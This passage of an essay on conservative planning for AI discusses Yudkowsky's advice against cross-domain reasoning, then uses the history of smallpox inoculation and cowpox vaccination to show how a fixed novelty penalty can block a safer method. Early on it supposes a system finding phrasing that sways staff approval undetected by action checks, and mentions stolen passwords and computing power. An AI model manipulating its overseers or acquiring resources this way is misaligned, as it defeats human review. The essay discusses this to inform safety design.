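Yudkowsky's 2022 advice, by contrast, applies conservatism to every subtask of thought. In the same list, he warns that many threats come from reasoning across separate subjects, and advises that a system should not think about its operators while designing a molecular tool. In the antibiotic example, an unrestricted search might discover that a certain phrase makes the staff more likely to approve a report. A check on actions would miss this because the phrase would look like ordinary writing.

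Applied strictly, the advice would rule out much research, because a discovery is surprising almost by definition. Yudkowsky made an exception for strange tasks that ought to have a slightly strange answer, but he didn't say how much surprise to allow. One compromise would permit surprising ideas about molecules but not about staff, passwords or computing power. If Gillen is right, a trained system may not stay within that limit, because its skill at getting what it lacks applies in all these areas. A separate check on actions would still be necessary, which could catch a stolen password more easily than a persuasive phrase.

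### Cowpox and smallpox

Sometimes the new method is safer. In eighteenth-century Britain, doctors protected people from smallpox by inoculation, putting material from a smallpox sore into a small cut in the skin. The patient usually had a mild case and was then immune. Inoculation killed roughly 1% to 2% of patients, while smallpox caught naturally killed perhaps 20% to 30%. Inoculated patients could also infect other people.

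In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner gave a boy cowpox instead, a mild disease that dairy workers often caught from cows. The boy didn't become ill when Jenner later exposed him to smallpox. This method, vaccination, could not start a smallpox outbreak and proved far less deadly. In the United States in the 1960s, about one first-time vaccination in a million was fatal. Early vaccination was more dangerous, partly because the material sometimes carried other infections.

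A conservative planner in 1796 would have chosen inoculation, which British doctors had practised for about 75 years, and this was reasonable on the medical evidence of the time. One patient surviving vaccination showed very little about its risk, since one in ten patients would survive even a treatment that killed 90%. By the rule of three, about 200 vaccinations without a death would have put the risk below 1.5%, the middle of the range for inoculation. But if 10,000 people a year were inoculated at that risk, about 150 of them died in each year that vaccination was delayed, not counting deaths among the people they infected.

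A conservative planner's choices depend heavily on whether it looks for plans that are familiar or plans that have been approved. No doctor had approved cowpox as a treatment, but people on dairy farms had been catching it and recovering for generations, so a planner that relied on familiarity would have had more reason to try it than one that relied on approval. Approval was the better test in the case of burglary, which is familiar but not approved.

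The formula with a fixed weight also handles this case badly. Suppose the score is the number of survivors per 100 patients. Inoculation scores 98.5 with a distance of 0, and vaccination scores nearly 100 with a distance of 0.5. At w = 5, vaccination loses 2.5 points to the penalty and gains at most 1.5 from its lower death rate. The system would still choose inoculation after a million safe vaccinations, unless the designers reduced the penalty as evidence accumulated or somebody added vaccination to the approved plans.
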